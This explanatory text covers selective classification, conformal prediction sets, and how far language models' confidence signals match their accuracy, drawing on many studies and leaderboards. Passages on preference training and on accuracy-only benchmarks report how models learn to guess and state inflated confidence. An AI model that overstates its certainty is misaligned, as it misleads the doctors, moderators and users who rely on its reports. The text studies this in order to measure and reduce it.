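An ideal order places every correct answer before every error, so a classifier with 80% accuracy would make no errors at answer rates up to 80%. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures how far real classifiers fall below this ideal. In the ten-case example, the gap is 25 percentage points at an answer rate of 40% and 12.5 points at 80%.

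They prove an upper bound on the gap that adds up several sources of error:

- ambiguous cases, which nobody could classify reliably
- a model too simple to fit the true pattern
- confidence that ranks cases in the wrong order
- chance variation in a finite test set
- practical faults such as incomplete training and distribution shift

Part of the gap can be impossible to close. Model A, from the section on ROC curves, has a confidence of 0.8 for every patient and classifies 80% of them correctly. At an answer rate of 50%, its expected accuracy is still 80% and the ideal is 100%, so the gap is 20 points. If nothing in the data distinguishes the patients within each risk group, no confidence score could reduce that gap.

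Rabanser and Papernot's bound, which they call an "error budget", works better as a checklist, because a single change can affect several terms and the terms only give an upper limit on the gap. Their experiments support the individual items. Larger networks came closer to the ideal on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of cars, and the gap was larger for images whose labels people disagreed about.

They tested a small convolutional network, an 18-layer ResNet and a 50-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100. Their most useful result is that temperature scaling lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of all three but left the gap almost unchanged. Ensembles of five networks reduced the gap most, because averaging several predictions can change which cases rank highest. Temperature scaling can also reorder cases when there are more than two classes (see the section on recalibration), but the effect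 is small.

Some recalibration methods make selective classification worse. Histogram binning gives every case in a band the same confidence, so a classifier that can answer only some of them has to choose at random. Rabanser and Papernot also cite a 2024 study in which vector scaling consistently made the ranking of errors worse. A developer who wants both good probabilities and a good ranking should check the curve again after recalibrating.

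Training a second model to predict which of the classifier's answers are right can show whether a better order is possible. If the second model separates right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence does, the input contains information that the confidence leaves out. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that no better order exists, because another model might have succeeded.

### Prediction sets

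A doctor may find "pneumonia or bronchitis" more useful than no answer. Conformal prediction produces such sets from any classifier that gives scores. Vovk and collaborators developed the theory over decades, according to Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. The simplest version, *split conformal prediction*, works as follows:

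1. Set aside n labelled calibration cases that the training algorithm never uses.
2. For each one, compute the score 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the true class. A high score means that the classifier considered the truth unlikely.
3. Choose the target rate, such as 90%. Multiply it by n + 1, round up to get k, and take the kth smallest score as the threshold q.
4. For a new input, return every class with a probability of at least 1 − q.

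With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, k is 0.9 × 100 = 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.15. When the classifier gives three diseases probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the set contains the first two. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04 give a set with one disease, and 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 give a set with all three.

The method guarantees that the set contains the true class with a probability of at least 90%. This probability is the method's *coverage*. The proof's only assumption about the data is that the 99 calibration cases and the new case are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable.

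The new case also has a score for its true class, which is still unknown. If there are no ties, exchangeability makes that score equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The set includes the true class if this score is at or below the threshold, which happens exactly when it is among the 90 smallest. The probability of that is 90/100.

The proof does not depend on the quality of the classifier, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the method as needing no assumptions about the model. The proof therefore holds even when the model is overconfident. Models A and B rank patients identically, but B's probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01 where A's are 0.8 and 0.2. Both models give the true class the lower probability for about 20% of patients. The 90th smallest score will therefore almost certainly be 0.8 for A and 0.99 for B, and both models return "ill or healthy"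 for every patient.

Those sets have 100% coverage but are useless. A poor classifier meets the coverage guarantee by returning large sets, so a fair comparison of classifiers at the same coverage must include the size of their sets.

This version can also return an empty set. If each of ten classes has a probability of 0.1, the prediction is as uncertain as possible, but no class reaches the 0.15 threshold, so the set is empty. A developer can treat an empty set as a refusal or add the most likely class, which cannot lower coverage.

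### Why the guarantee holds only on average

A 90% coverage rate is an average over all cases, so the prediction sets for some groups can be right less often. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients are healthy and 200 are ill, and the sets contain the true answer for 95% of the healthy patients but only 70% of the ill ones. Then 760 + 140 = 900 sets are correct, which meets the 90% rate, but the method misses the true answer for 60 of the 200 ill patients, who most need a correct one.

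Coverage can also differ by the size of the set. If half the sets contain one class and are right 84% of the time, and the other half contain two and are right 96% of the time, the average is again 90%. A clinic that acts on single-class sets and refers the rest would be wrong about 16% of the patients it doesn't refer. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method suits that clinic better because it directly controls the error among answered cases.

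The 90% coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. The coverage a hospital actually gets from its own threshold varies around 90%, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points for 99 calibration cases and about one point for 999.

Ideally, the sets would have 90% coverage for patients with any given measurements. Angelopoulos and Bates report that Vovk, Lei and Wasserman proved this impossible for arbitrary continuous distributions, and that Barber and colleagues later worked out limits on what weaker versions can achieve. When inputs vary continuously, the calibration data almost never include a patient with exactly the same measurements as a new patient, so the data can't rule out that patients with those measurements differ from everyone similar to them. A method that has to allow for every possible distribution could guard against this only by returning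 sets too large to be useful.

A developer can guarantee coverage for each of a few large groups by calculating a separate threshold from each group's calibration cases. The earlier proof then applies within each group. A 90% target needs at least nine calibration cases per group, because with eight, k would be 9 and there is no ninth score. In practice, the developer needs many more for the coverage to be close to 90%. Groups that the developer did not define still have no guarantee.

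### Changed data

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, and coverage can then fall below the target without any visible sign. Suppose the hospital above moves its model to a clinic where half the patients are ill. If the patients within each group look the same as before, coverage drops to 82.5%, the average of 95% and 70%.

Separate thresholds for the two classes prevent this. The developer uses the ill patients in the calibration data to set the threshold for including "ill" in the set, and the healthy patients to set the threshold for "healthy". Each class then has 90% coverage, so any mixture of them does too. However, more sets will contain both classes, because the threshold for "ill" has to be looser than before.

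If the mix of inputs changes but the disease frequencies for each kind of input do not, the developer can reweight the calibration cases. Suppose 10% of the calibration patients are over 80 but 30% of the new patients are. Each older calibration patient then counts three times and each younger one 0.78 times, and the threshold is the score at which the accumulated weight reaches about 90% of the total. Reweighting requires a good estimate of how the mix has changed. It cannot help with a new scanner whose pictures look unlike anything in the calibration data, because there are no similar cases to give more weight.

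If the true class is known soon after each prediction, the developer can keep adjusting the threshold, q. For a 90% target, one version raises q by 0.045 whenever a set misses the true class and lowers it by 0.005 whenever a set contains it, so nine correct sets cancel one miss. If misses were more common than one in ten, q would keep rising until the sets contained every class and the misses stopped. Over 1,000 predictions, this keeps the miss rate within about two percentage points of 10%, however the data change. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the miss rate can still exceed 10% in some weeks if it is lower in others.

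Selective classifiers also perform worse when the data change. Rabanser and Papernot tested theirs on distorted CIFAR-10 images and on tissue slides from a different hospital. The gap between actual and ideal performance grew as the distortions became more severe, so declining the least confident cases removed fewer of the errors. A threshold that guaranteed a 5% error rate on the old data no longer carries that guarantee on the new data, so the developer has to set it again using new labelled cases.

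### What people do with confidence figures

Many systems answer every case and show their confidence to a person, who makes the decision. In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) recommend telling doctors how accurate an AI system has been on cases like the current one. Their evidence comes from an experiment with 272 participants that Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) reported in *Beyond Predictions*.

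The participants were US adults recruited online. They saw facts about a person, such as age, education and occupation, and judged whether that person earned more than $80,000. After ten practice cases, they judged 40 for a bonus, learning the right answer after each. The AI system was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The researchers chose the 40 cases so that the system was right on exactly 32.

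| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer and its overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% |
| The answer and its confidence | 82.5% |
| The answer, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Copying the AI every time would have scored 80%. Only the groups that saw the AI's confidence or its accuracy on similar people did significantly better than the group without AI, with about two more correct answers out of 40. The researchers recruited the group without AI in a separate batch, so differences between the batches may have contributed to this gain.

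The figures for similar people came from a second model, a decision tree trained to predict where the random forest would be wrong. This is the kind of check described above for Rabanser and Papernot's gap. The tree was right only 66% of the time, so its predictions provided limited information.

On four of the AI's eight errors, its confidence and its accuracy on similar people were both misleadingly high. Participants who saw the confidence had 2.8 times the odds of following these errors compared with those who saw only the answer, and participants who saw the accuracy on similar people had 1.9 times the odds. On the other four errors, where both figures were suitably low, the odds were about 40% and 45% lower, respectively. Overconfidence therefore led participants to follow errors they might have rejected if they had seen no figure.

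These results do not fit well with the 2026 article's claim that showing accuracy on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. People who saw this accuracy followed such errors slightly less often than people who saw the AI's confidence, but the difference was not significant, and both groups followed them more often than people who saw only the answer. The confidence group also scored slightly higher overall. The recommendation for doctors may still be good, but an experiment on guessing incomes gives it little support.

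In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) studied misleading confidence more directly by giving 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants first answered alone, then saw scripted advice with high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The advice was right on ten of the puzzles.

On eight puzzles, correct advice came with high confidence and wrong advice with low confidence, and participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after the advice. On seven others, the confidence levels were reversed, and accuracy rose by only two points. Participants tended to accept wrong advice given with high confidence and reject correct advice given with low confidence. They also rated confident advice as more useful.

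Fregosi and colleagues call their two conditions calibrated and miscalibrated, but they labelled each piece of advice separately instead of comparing confidence with accuracy over many cases. A calibrated classifier is wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 0.9 confidence, and they would count each of those errors as miscalibrated. Their experiment therefore tests how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones more than it tests calibration. Each puzzle also appeared in the same condition for every participant, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the result, although the researchers chose them to be similarly difficult.

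Other results are mixed. Fregosi and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which people trusted an AI more when its confidence was above 80% and less when it was below 60%. They also mention a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou suggesting that deliberately exaggerating an AI's confidence can sometimes improve people's decisions. Exaggeration could help if people otherwise give good advice too little weight, but it would mislead anyone who takes the number literally, including a developer who uses it in Chow's rule.

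Chow's cost of referral has to include the mistakes of the person who receives the case. In the income experiment, people without AI were wrong 22% of the time. If an error costs 1, referring a case to them costs at least 0.22, even if their time is free, so the classifier should answer whenever its probability of being right is above 0.78. The right threshold may be lower still, because cases that are difficult for the classifier may also be difficult for people. A developer should therefore measure human accuracy on the cases the classifier would refer, since accuracy on all cases could make referral look better than it is.

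## Do language models know when their classifications are wrong?

A language model predicts the next piece of a text, but developers also use it as a classifier to pick one of four exam answers, sort customer emails, decide whether a post breaks a site's rules, or mark another model's answers right or wrong. Someone can check the label in each of these tasks, so we can compare confidence with accuracy as we did for image networks. However, developers can measure a language model's confidence in at least four ways, which can give very different numbers for the same answer.

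### Four confidence signals

Suppose a model has to decide whether a post contains a threat, and must answer "A" for yes or "B" for no.

Developers can measure a language model's confidence by the probability it gives to the answer token. Tokens are the short units in which the model produces text. At each step, the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the model must answer "A" for a threat or "B" for no threat, the developer takes the probabilities of those two tokens and rescales them to sum to one. If their logits are 5 and 3, "A" gets 0.88. This is the closest equivalent of an ordinary classifier's confidence, but many commercial services hide it. It is also a poor measure of confidence when the model writes out its reasoning first. Once the model has written "this is a threat, so the answer is", the next token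 is almost certain to be "A", however doubtful the reasoning was.

A developer can ask the model to give a confidence percentage with its answer, such as "85%". This works with any model, but the number is itself generated text and can change with the wording of the request.

A developer can estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question ten times with random sampling switched on and counting how often each answer appears. Ten samples give only a rough estimate. If the model answers "A" 80% of the time in the long run, the share of "A" in ten samples has a standard deviation of 13 percentage points.

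A developer can train a function to predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer is correct. To do this, the developer collects questions with known answers and records which ones the model answers correctly. The function is often a *probe*, a weighted sum of the activations in one layer.

| Signal | Access to internals | Calls per case |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Yes, at least to the output probabilities | 1 |
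| Stated percentage | No | 1 |
| Agreement among samples | No | as many as there are samples |
| Trained predictor | Yes, plus labelled questions for training | 1 or 2 |

A threshold chosen for one signal doesn't carry over to another. The same post might have a token probability of 0.98, a stated percentage of 85% and agreement of nine out of ten. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) tests ways to estimate the calibration error of four models' token probabilities without looking at those probabilities. Stated percentages gave a poor estimate. Repeated sampling did better as the number of calls rose, as expected, because the share of "A" answers approaches the token probability when the model answers without reasoning.

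### Why training on preferences can distort token probabilities

Early results on token probabilities were encouraging. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions presented in a suitable format. They also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question. These predictions were good on familiar tasks but less well calibrated on new ones.

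OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) measured the model's calibration at two stages of training, again using token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. After *pretraining*, when the model had only learned to predict text, its confidence closely matched its accuracy. The match was worse after post-training, which included training on human preferences. Both reports describe models that are several generations old.

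Pretraining minimizes log loss, a proper scoring rule, so if "B" follows a certain kind of text 70% of the time, the model gets the lowest expected loss by giving "B" a probability of 0.7. The training sets are also too large for the model to memorize in full, which limits the overfitting that made image networks overconfident.

In preference training, the model generates answers, and a second model fitted to people's choices gives each answer a reward. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and "B" has a 0.7 chance of being right and "A" a 0.3 chance. A model that outputs "B" 70% of the time and "A" 30% of the time earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average. A model that always outputs "B" earns 0.70. Training therefore pushes the model's probability of outputting "B" towards 1, although the chance that "B" is right is still 0.7.

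Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, which limits the distortion but does not remove it. With the most common penalty, a KL divergence multiplied by a constant β, the best new probability of an answer is proportional to

old probability × exp(reward / β).

If the reward for "B" is one point higher than for "A" and β is 0.5, the odds of "B" increase by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4. They go from 2.3 to 17, so the probability of "B" rises from 0.70 to 0.95 without any new information about the question.

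*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites Kapoor and colleagues (2024) as evidence of this distortion, and treats it as a reason to ask models for a percentage instead. Asking for a percentage does not avoid the problem entirely, because the percentage comes from the same post-trained model. Participants in Fregosi and colleagues' puzzle experiment rated confident advice as more useful. If the people whose preferences train a model react the same way, they will reward high percentages too.

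### Stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known current figures come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions that Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety collected from nearly 1,000 specialists. For Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam*, evaluators ask each model for an answer and a stated confidence. They square the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group of predictions, average the squares and take the root. The result, called the root-mean-square calibration error, runs from 0 to 100 and is never smaller than the ECE for the same groups.

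The table gives some of the leaderboard's figures for models named in the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, as of May 2026.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79 |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80 |

By the autumn, the most accurate entry on the leaderboard had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39. The runner-up had an accuracy of 46.5% and the lowest calibration error on the list, 20. The highest calibration error was 89.

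Much of the improvement could come from accuracy alone. A model that gives 90% confidence for every answer has an error of 85 when it is right 5% of the time and 45 when it is right 45% of the time, though its confidence is equally uninformative in both cases. But models also differ in their stated confidence. Two entries with accuracies of about 20% have errors of 34 and 65.

These numbers probably exaggerate how overconfident the models are in ordinary use. Contributors could submit a question only if several leading models had failed it or, for multiple choice, had done no better than chance. Selecting questions this way makes even a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with a confidence of 0.8 and gets 800 right. If an examiner keeps only the 200 it got wrong, its accuracy on those is zero and its calibration error is 80 percentage points. Models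 released after the exam were not used to select the questions, but they are likely to share some of the earlier models' mistakes.

Some of the official answers are also wrong. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check all 2,500 questions. The experts accepted 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The table shows how the corrections changed models' results on the text-only questions. The results were calculated from the models' stated confidence with the official scoring code.

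| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 40 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 45 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 56 | 46 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 66 | 57 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 73 | 63 |

On the questions whose wording or answer changed, GPT-5.2's error fell from 63 to 28, so part of the apparent overconfidence came from confident, correct answers that the original key had marked wrong. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, though the corrections did not especially help Qwen3-Max. A bigger worry is that they used models' answers to help find suspicious questions. Experts made the final decisions, but this procedure is more likely to find mistakes in the key that hurt models than ones that helped them. Even with that possible advantage, every model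 in the comparison had an error of at least 32.

### A test where the same models look good

ConfidenceBench, which also uses stated percentages, gives a much more favourable picture. It has 200 private multiple-choice questions with four options each: spatial puzzles, precise calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The researchers asked 15 models each question three times and computed the Brier score of each stated confidence against whether the answer was right. Guessing at random and stating 25% every time would score 0.1875.

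| | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | – | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | – | 0.141 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | – | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. Flash-Lite nearly always stated a confidence of either about 25% or between 80 and 100%, and it was severely overconfident on the spatial and word questions. Claude Opus 4.6, however, was underconfident on all four kinds of question.

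Claude Opus 4.6 therefore looks seriously overconfident on Humanity's Last Exam and slightly underconfident here, using the same confidence signal. I would not treat either result as a property of the model, because calibration also depends on the questions, and these two sets differ in difficulty and in how their questions were chosen.

The researchers conclude that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated, but their evidence is weak, because the two leading models tie to three decimal places and the Brier score measures discrimination as well as calibration. The human volunteer was right 70.5% of the time. Stating 70.5% confidence for every answer would have given a score of 0.705 × 0.295 = 0.208, and the volunteer's varied figures halved that. The same calculation for Gemini gives 0.143, which its stated confidence reduced only to 0.103. The volunteer's confidence was therefore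 a better guide to which answers were right than Gemini's, although this was one person, with internet access and a minute per question.

### Moderating posts and grading answers

Most posts in content moderation are harmless, so an overall calibration figure can hide the errors that matter. Suppose a model classifies 10,000 posts, 100 of which contain threats.

| Decision | Posts | Average confidence | Share correct |
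|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | 150 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Keep | 9,850 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| All | 10,000 | 0.989 | 0.993 |

With ten equal-width bins, every prediction falls in the top bin and the ECE is 0.004. Yet 40% of the people whose posts the site removed had done nothing wrong, and the model's confidence in those removals was 0.95. Whichever confidence signal a moderation team uses, it should check calibration separately for posts removed and posts left up.

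Researchers also use models as graders when they measure the calibration of other models, and grading errors can distort the result. On Humanity's Last Exam, OpenAI's o3-mini compares each answer with the official one. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time, but the grader rejects 5% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. The measured accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, so the model appears overconfident by four percentage points. Checking a sample of the grades by hand would show how large this effect is.

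### Ten models trained to predict their own accuracy

If stated percentages are unreliable, a developer with access to the weights can train a predictor instead. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, investigated what such a predictor learns. They used ten open-weight models (anyone can download the weights) from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, all small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

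The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 academic and professional subjects; MedMCQA, which covers medicine; and arithmetic problems that the researchers generated. Two of these sources had both a four-option and a ten-option version, which made five datasets. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so that success depended mostly on whether they had the answer stored.

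For each question, the researchers read off the token probabilities of the options and computed two quantities. *Accuracy* is the probability on the correct option. *Output consistency* measures how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

consistency = 1 − H(p) / log M

Here H(p) is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability.

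They then trained an adapted copy of each model, with a probe on its last layer, to predict the original model's accuracy on a question before the original answered it. The loss was the squared difference between the prediction and the accuracy. They held out whole categories to test the predictors on new topics. For instance, they trained a predictor on surgery, pharmacology and 16 other medical categories, then tested it on ophthalmology, physiology and skin disease. In arithmetic, they trained on easy addition and harder multiplication and tested on easy multiplication, which is much closer to the training categories than the held-out medical topics were to theirs.

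Before training, the models' stated percentages had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 on the held-out categories. The first figure is a weak baseline because the models were small and had only five tokens to answer a plain text prompt. The comparison also switches from stated percentages to a probe's predictions, so training alone may not explain the whole gain.

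The more important finding is what the predictions followed. The table shows correlations for one model, Qwen3.5-9B.

| Held-out questions | With accuracy | With consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, new topics | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic, similar problems | 0.99 | 0.84 |

Although the predictor was trained to predict accuracy, on the medical questions it had learned to measure how concentrated the model's answers were. Averaged over the ten models, its output correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy on the medical and academic datasets, by 0.12, but more strongly with accuracy on arithmetic, by 0.27.

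Yax and colleagues suspected that distance from the training questions was responsible, so they tested every predictor on every dataset. Predictors trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on the other subjects. Those trained on medicine or academic subjects tracked consistency everywhere, including on arithmetic. They also measured how far each of 38,581 test questions lay from the nearest training questions, using a separate model that places similar texts close together. The further a question was from the training questions, the more its prediction resembled consistency rather than accuracy (a correlation of 0.49).

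The two abilities also appeared at different times. Predictions followed consistency early in training but matched accuracy on individual training questions only later. Outside arithmetic, this second ability did not carry over to the held-out topics.

The researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network to test whether it simply copies consistency from the output probabilities, which the model computes from its last layer. The predictions still tracked consistency, but most of the advantage for accuracy on arithmetic disappeared.

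The correlations don't show that the predictions are calibrated, because halving every prediction would leave the correlations unchanged. The experiment also covered only small models that answered without reasoning. Arithmetic differs from medicine in more ways than distance, but the same pattern appeared when predictors trained on arithmetic were tested on other subjects, which makes distance a good explanation.

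### Why a repeated error goes unnoticed

Consistency is a reasonable substitute for accuracy when a model's most consistent answers are usually correct. It fails when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

| Case | Probabilities of A, B, C, D | Right answer | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fact | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | A | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Repeated error | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | B | 0.01 | 0.88 |
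| Pure guess | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | A | 0.25 | 0 |

A predictor whose only input is consistency must assign the same probability to the first two cases. If 80% of such cases in its training data are correct facts, the best probability is 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.78. This is calibrated on average, like the spam filter that gave 0.8 to easy and hard emails alike, but no threshold will separate the errors from the facts. In a subject where only half of these cases are correct, the right probability is 0.49, so a predictor that still outputs 0.78 is overconfident by 29 percentage points.

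Yax and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy was close to zero on many medical questions because the model kept choosing the same wrong option. The predictor strongly overestimated the model's accuracy on many of these questions. It never predicted less than 25%, the accuracy of a blind guess among four options.

Asking the model again does not help show whether its classification is wrong. In both of the first two cases, the chance that ten independent samples are all "A" is 0.97¹⁰, or 74%. A thousand samples would only estimate the same probabilities more precisely. Similarly, a model grader with a wrong fact stored in its weights can reject a correct answer all ten times.

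Yax and colleagues argue that errors learned from false statements in training text may be undetectable from a model's internal state, because a model can absorb a false statement as firmly as a true one, leaving the same internal signal. This seems right for facts recalled in one step. A model that reasons at length, which their experiment did not allow, might sometimes detect that an answer contradicts something else it has stored. Otherwise the correction has to come from outside, for example from a source document, labelled cases in the same subject, or another model that makes different mistakes.

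### Scores that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that giving points only for right answers rewards guessing over abstaining, even for a model with accurate probabilities. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Abstaining therefore never scores better than guessing, and a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average.

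Suppose two models each have the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets 12 of them right and scores 72, so it ranks higher despite 28 wrong answers. Developers who train and select models by accuracy will end up with models that guess. The Humanity's Last Exam leaderboard ranks models by accuracy, although Scale Labs stresses that calibration error matters too.

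The remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. Let a wrong answer lose c points, and let p be the probability of being right. Answering earns

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

on average, and abstaining earns 0. Abstaining is better when p < c × (1 − p), which rearranges to p < c / (1 + c). To make abstention better below a chosen confidence t, we set c / (1 + c) = t and solve for c:

c = t / (1 − t)

A confidence threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, 0.75 requires 3 points, and 0.9 requires 9. With a penalty of 1, the guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, and the model that guessed on 40 questions scores 44 instead of 72. This is Chow's rule written as an exam score. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the instructions so that a model can adjust to it.

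The penalty makes abstention worthwhile, but the model still needs accurate confidence to abstain on the right questions. If its confidence is 0.95 on answers that are right 70% of the time, it will answer at a threshold of 0.9 and lose an average of 0.3 × 9 − 0.7 = 2 points per question. For the same reason, the penalty would not prevent a repeated error.

### Training with a proper scoring rule

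A fixed penalty tests confidence at one threshold. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead had the model state a confidence and subtracted its Brier score from the usual reward. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

y − (q − y)².

When the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward works out as

p² − (q − p)².

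The second term is zero only if the model states q = p, so the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. The first term rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Log loss is a proper scoring rule, but it can still reward a deliberately absurd answer more than an honest guess. An honest 20% guess would earn 0.2 for expected correctness minus an expected log loss of 0.5, or −0.3, while an absurd answer with a stated confidence of 0 would earn 0. With the Brier score, the honest guess would earn 0.04, which still beats the absurd answer's 0.

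Damani and colleagues reported better calibration with no loss of accuracy, including on datasets outside the training set, whereas training on right-or-wrong rewards alone made calibration worse. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) also trained a model to state calibrated confidence. After training, most of the model's remaining errors came with low confidence instead of high, with no loss of accuracy. The model also became less confident in its correct answers, so a user would want to know how many of them fell below the threshold for acting on an answer.

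Yax and colleagues' experiment suggests that such training has a limit. Their predictors were trained to minimize the squared difference from a model's accuracy, which leads to the same predictions as minimizing the Brier score on the model's sampled answers. The predictors were therefore, in effect, also trained on a proper scoring rule, yet they still missed repeated errors on unfamiliar topics. A scoring rule rewards the best probability that the available information supports, without adding to that information.

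### Recalibrating a model that hides its probabilities

Developers who can see a language model's token probabilities can fit a temperature, as they would for any other classifier. Many developers can neither see these probabilities nor train the model. Plaud and colleagues show that these developers can still fit a temperature for yes-or-no questions, using a single query per labelled case.

Their method relies on a setting called logit_bias, which some services offer and which adds a chosen number to the logit of a chosen token. For the post that may contain a threat, it works as follows:

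1. Choose a threshold t between 0 and 1 at random.
2. Add −ln(t / (1 − t)) to the logit of "A".
3. Ask the question with random sampling switched off. The model outputs "A" exactly when its original probability of "A" was at least t.

With t = 0.9, the added number is −2.2. If the original probability of "A" was 0.95, its logit was 2.9 above that of "B". Adding −2.2 reduces the difference to 0.7, so the answer is still "A". If the probability was 0.80, the difference was only 1.4, so the answer switches to "B".

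One such answer reveals very little about one post, but the answers add up. To estimate the Brier score, the developer draws t uniformly and gives each threatening post a score of 2(1 − t) if the model outputs "B", and each harmless post a score of 2t if it outputs "A". All other posts score 0. For a threatening post with a hidden probability s, the model outputs "B" when t is above s, so the average score over all thresholds is

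∫ 2(1 − t) dt from s to 1 = (1 − s)²,

which is the post's Brier score. The random thresholds add some noise. With 1,024 posts, they add a standard deviation of at most about 0.018 to the average.

The same idea gives an estimate of the log loss at any temperature, and the developer picks the temperature with the lowest estimate. With a finite number of cases, the obvious estimate falls to zero as the temperature grows without limit, so the developer can end up with a temperature that is far too high. Plaud and colleagues fix this by estimating only the difference from the loss of a constant 0.5 prediction. They also draw thresholds near 0 and 1 more often, since confident errors contribute most to log loss.

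They tested the method on four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using yes-or-no questions from BoolQ and a converted version of the multiple-choice test MMLU. With 1,024 original questions for fitting, one query per case achieved over 98% of the log loss improvement from ordinary temperature scaling with full access. Reconstructing each probability through repeated queries required five or six queries per case to match that result.

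Measuring the calibration error itself this way takes more cases. Their bounds imply that cutting the squared error of the estimate to a tenth takes about 320 times as many cases, compared with 32 times when the probabilities are visible. Their simulations closely matched these bounds. They simulated a restricted service by hiding the open models' probabilities, so a commercial service might behave less predictably. The fitted temperature worked well in practice, but they have not proved that it approaches the best one as the number of cases grows.

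A moderation team could use the fitted temperature without seeing any probabilities. Suppose the temperature is 2 and the team wants to remove a post only if the corrected probability of a threat is at least 0.9. That threshold is a corrected logit of 2.2, which corresponds to an original logit of 4.4, or a probability of 0.988. The team adds −4.4 to the logit of "A" for every new post and removes the post if the model still outputs "A". This works only for direct yes-or-no answers and only if the service lets users adjust a token's logit. The temperature applies to token probabilities, so it cannot correct percentages that the model states in words.
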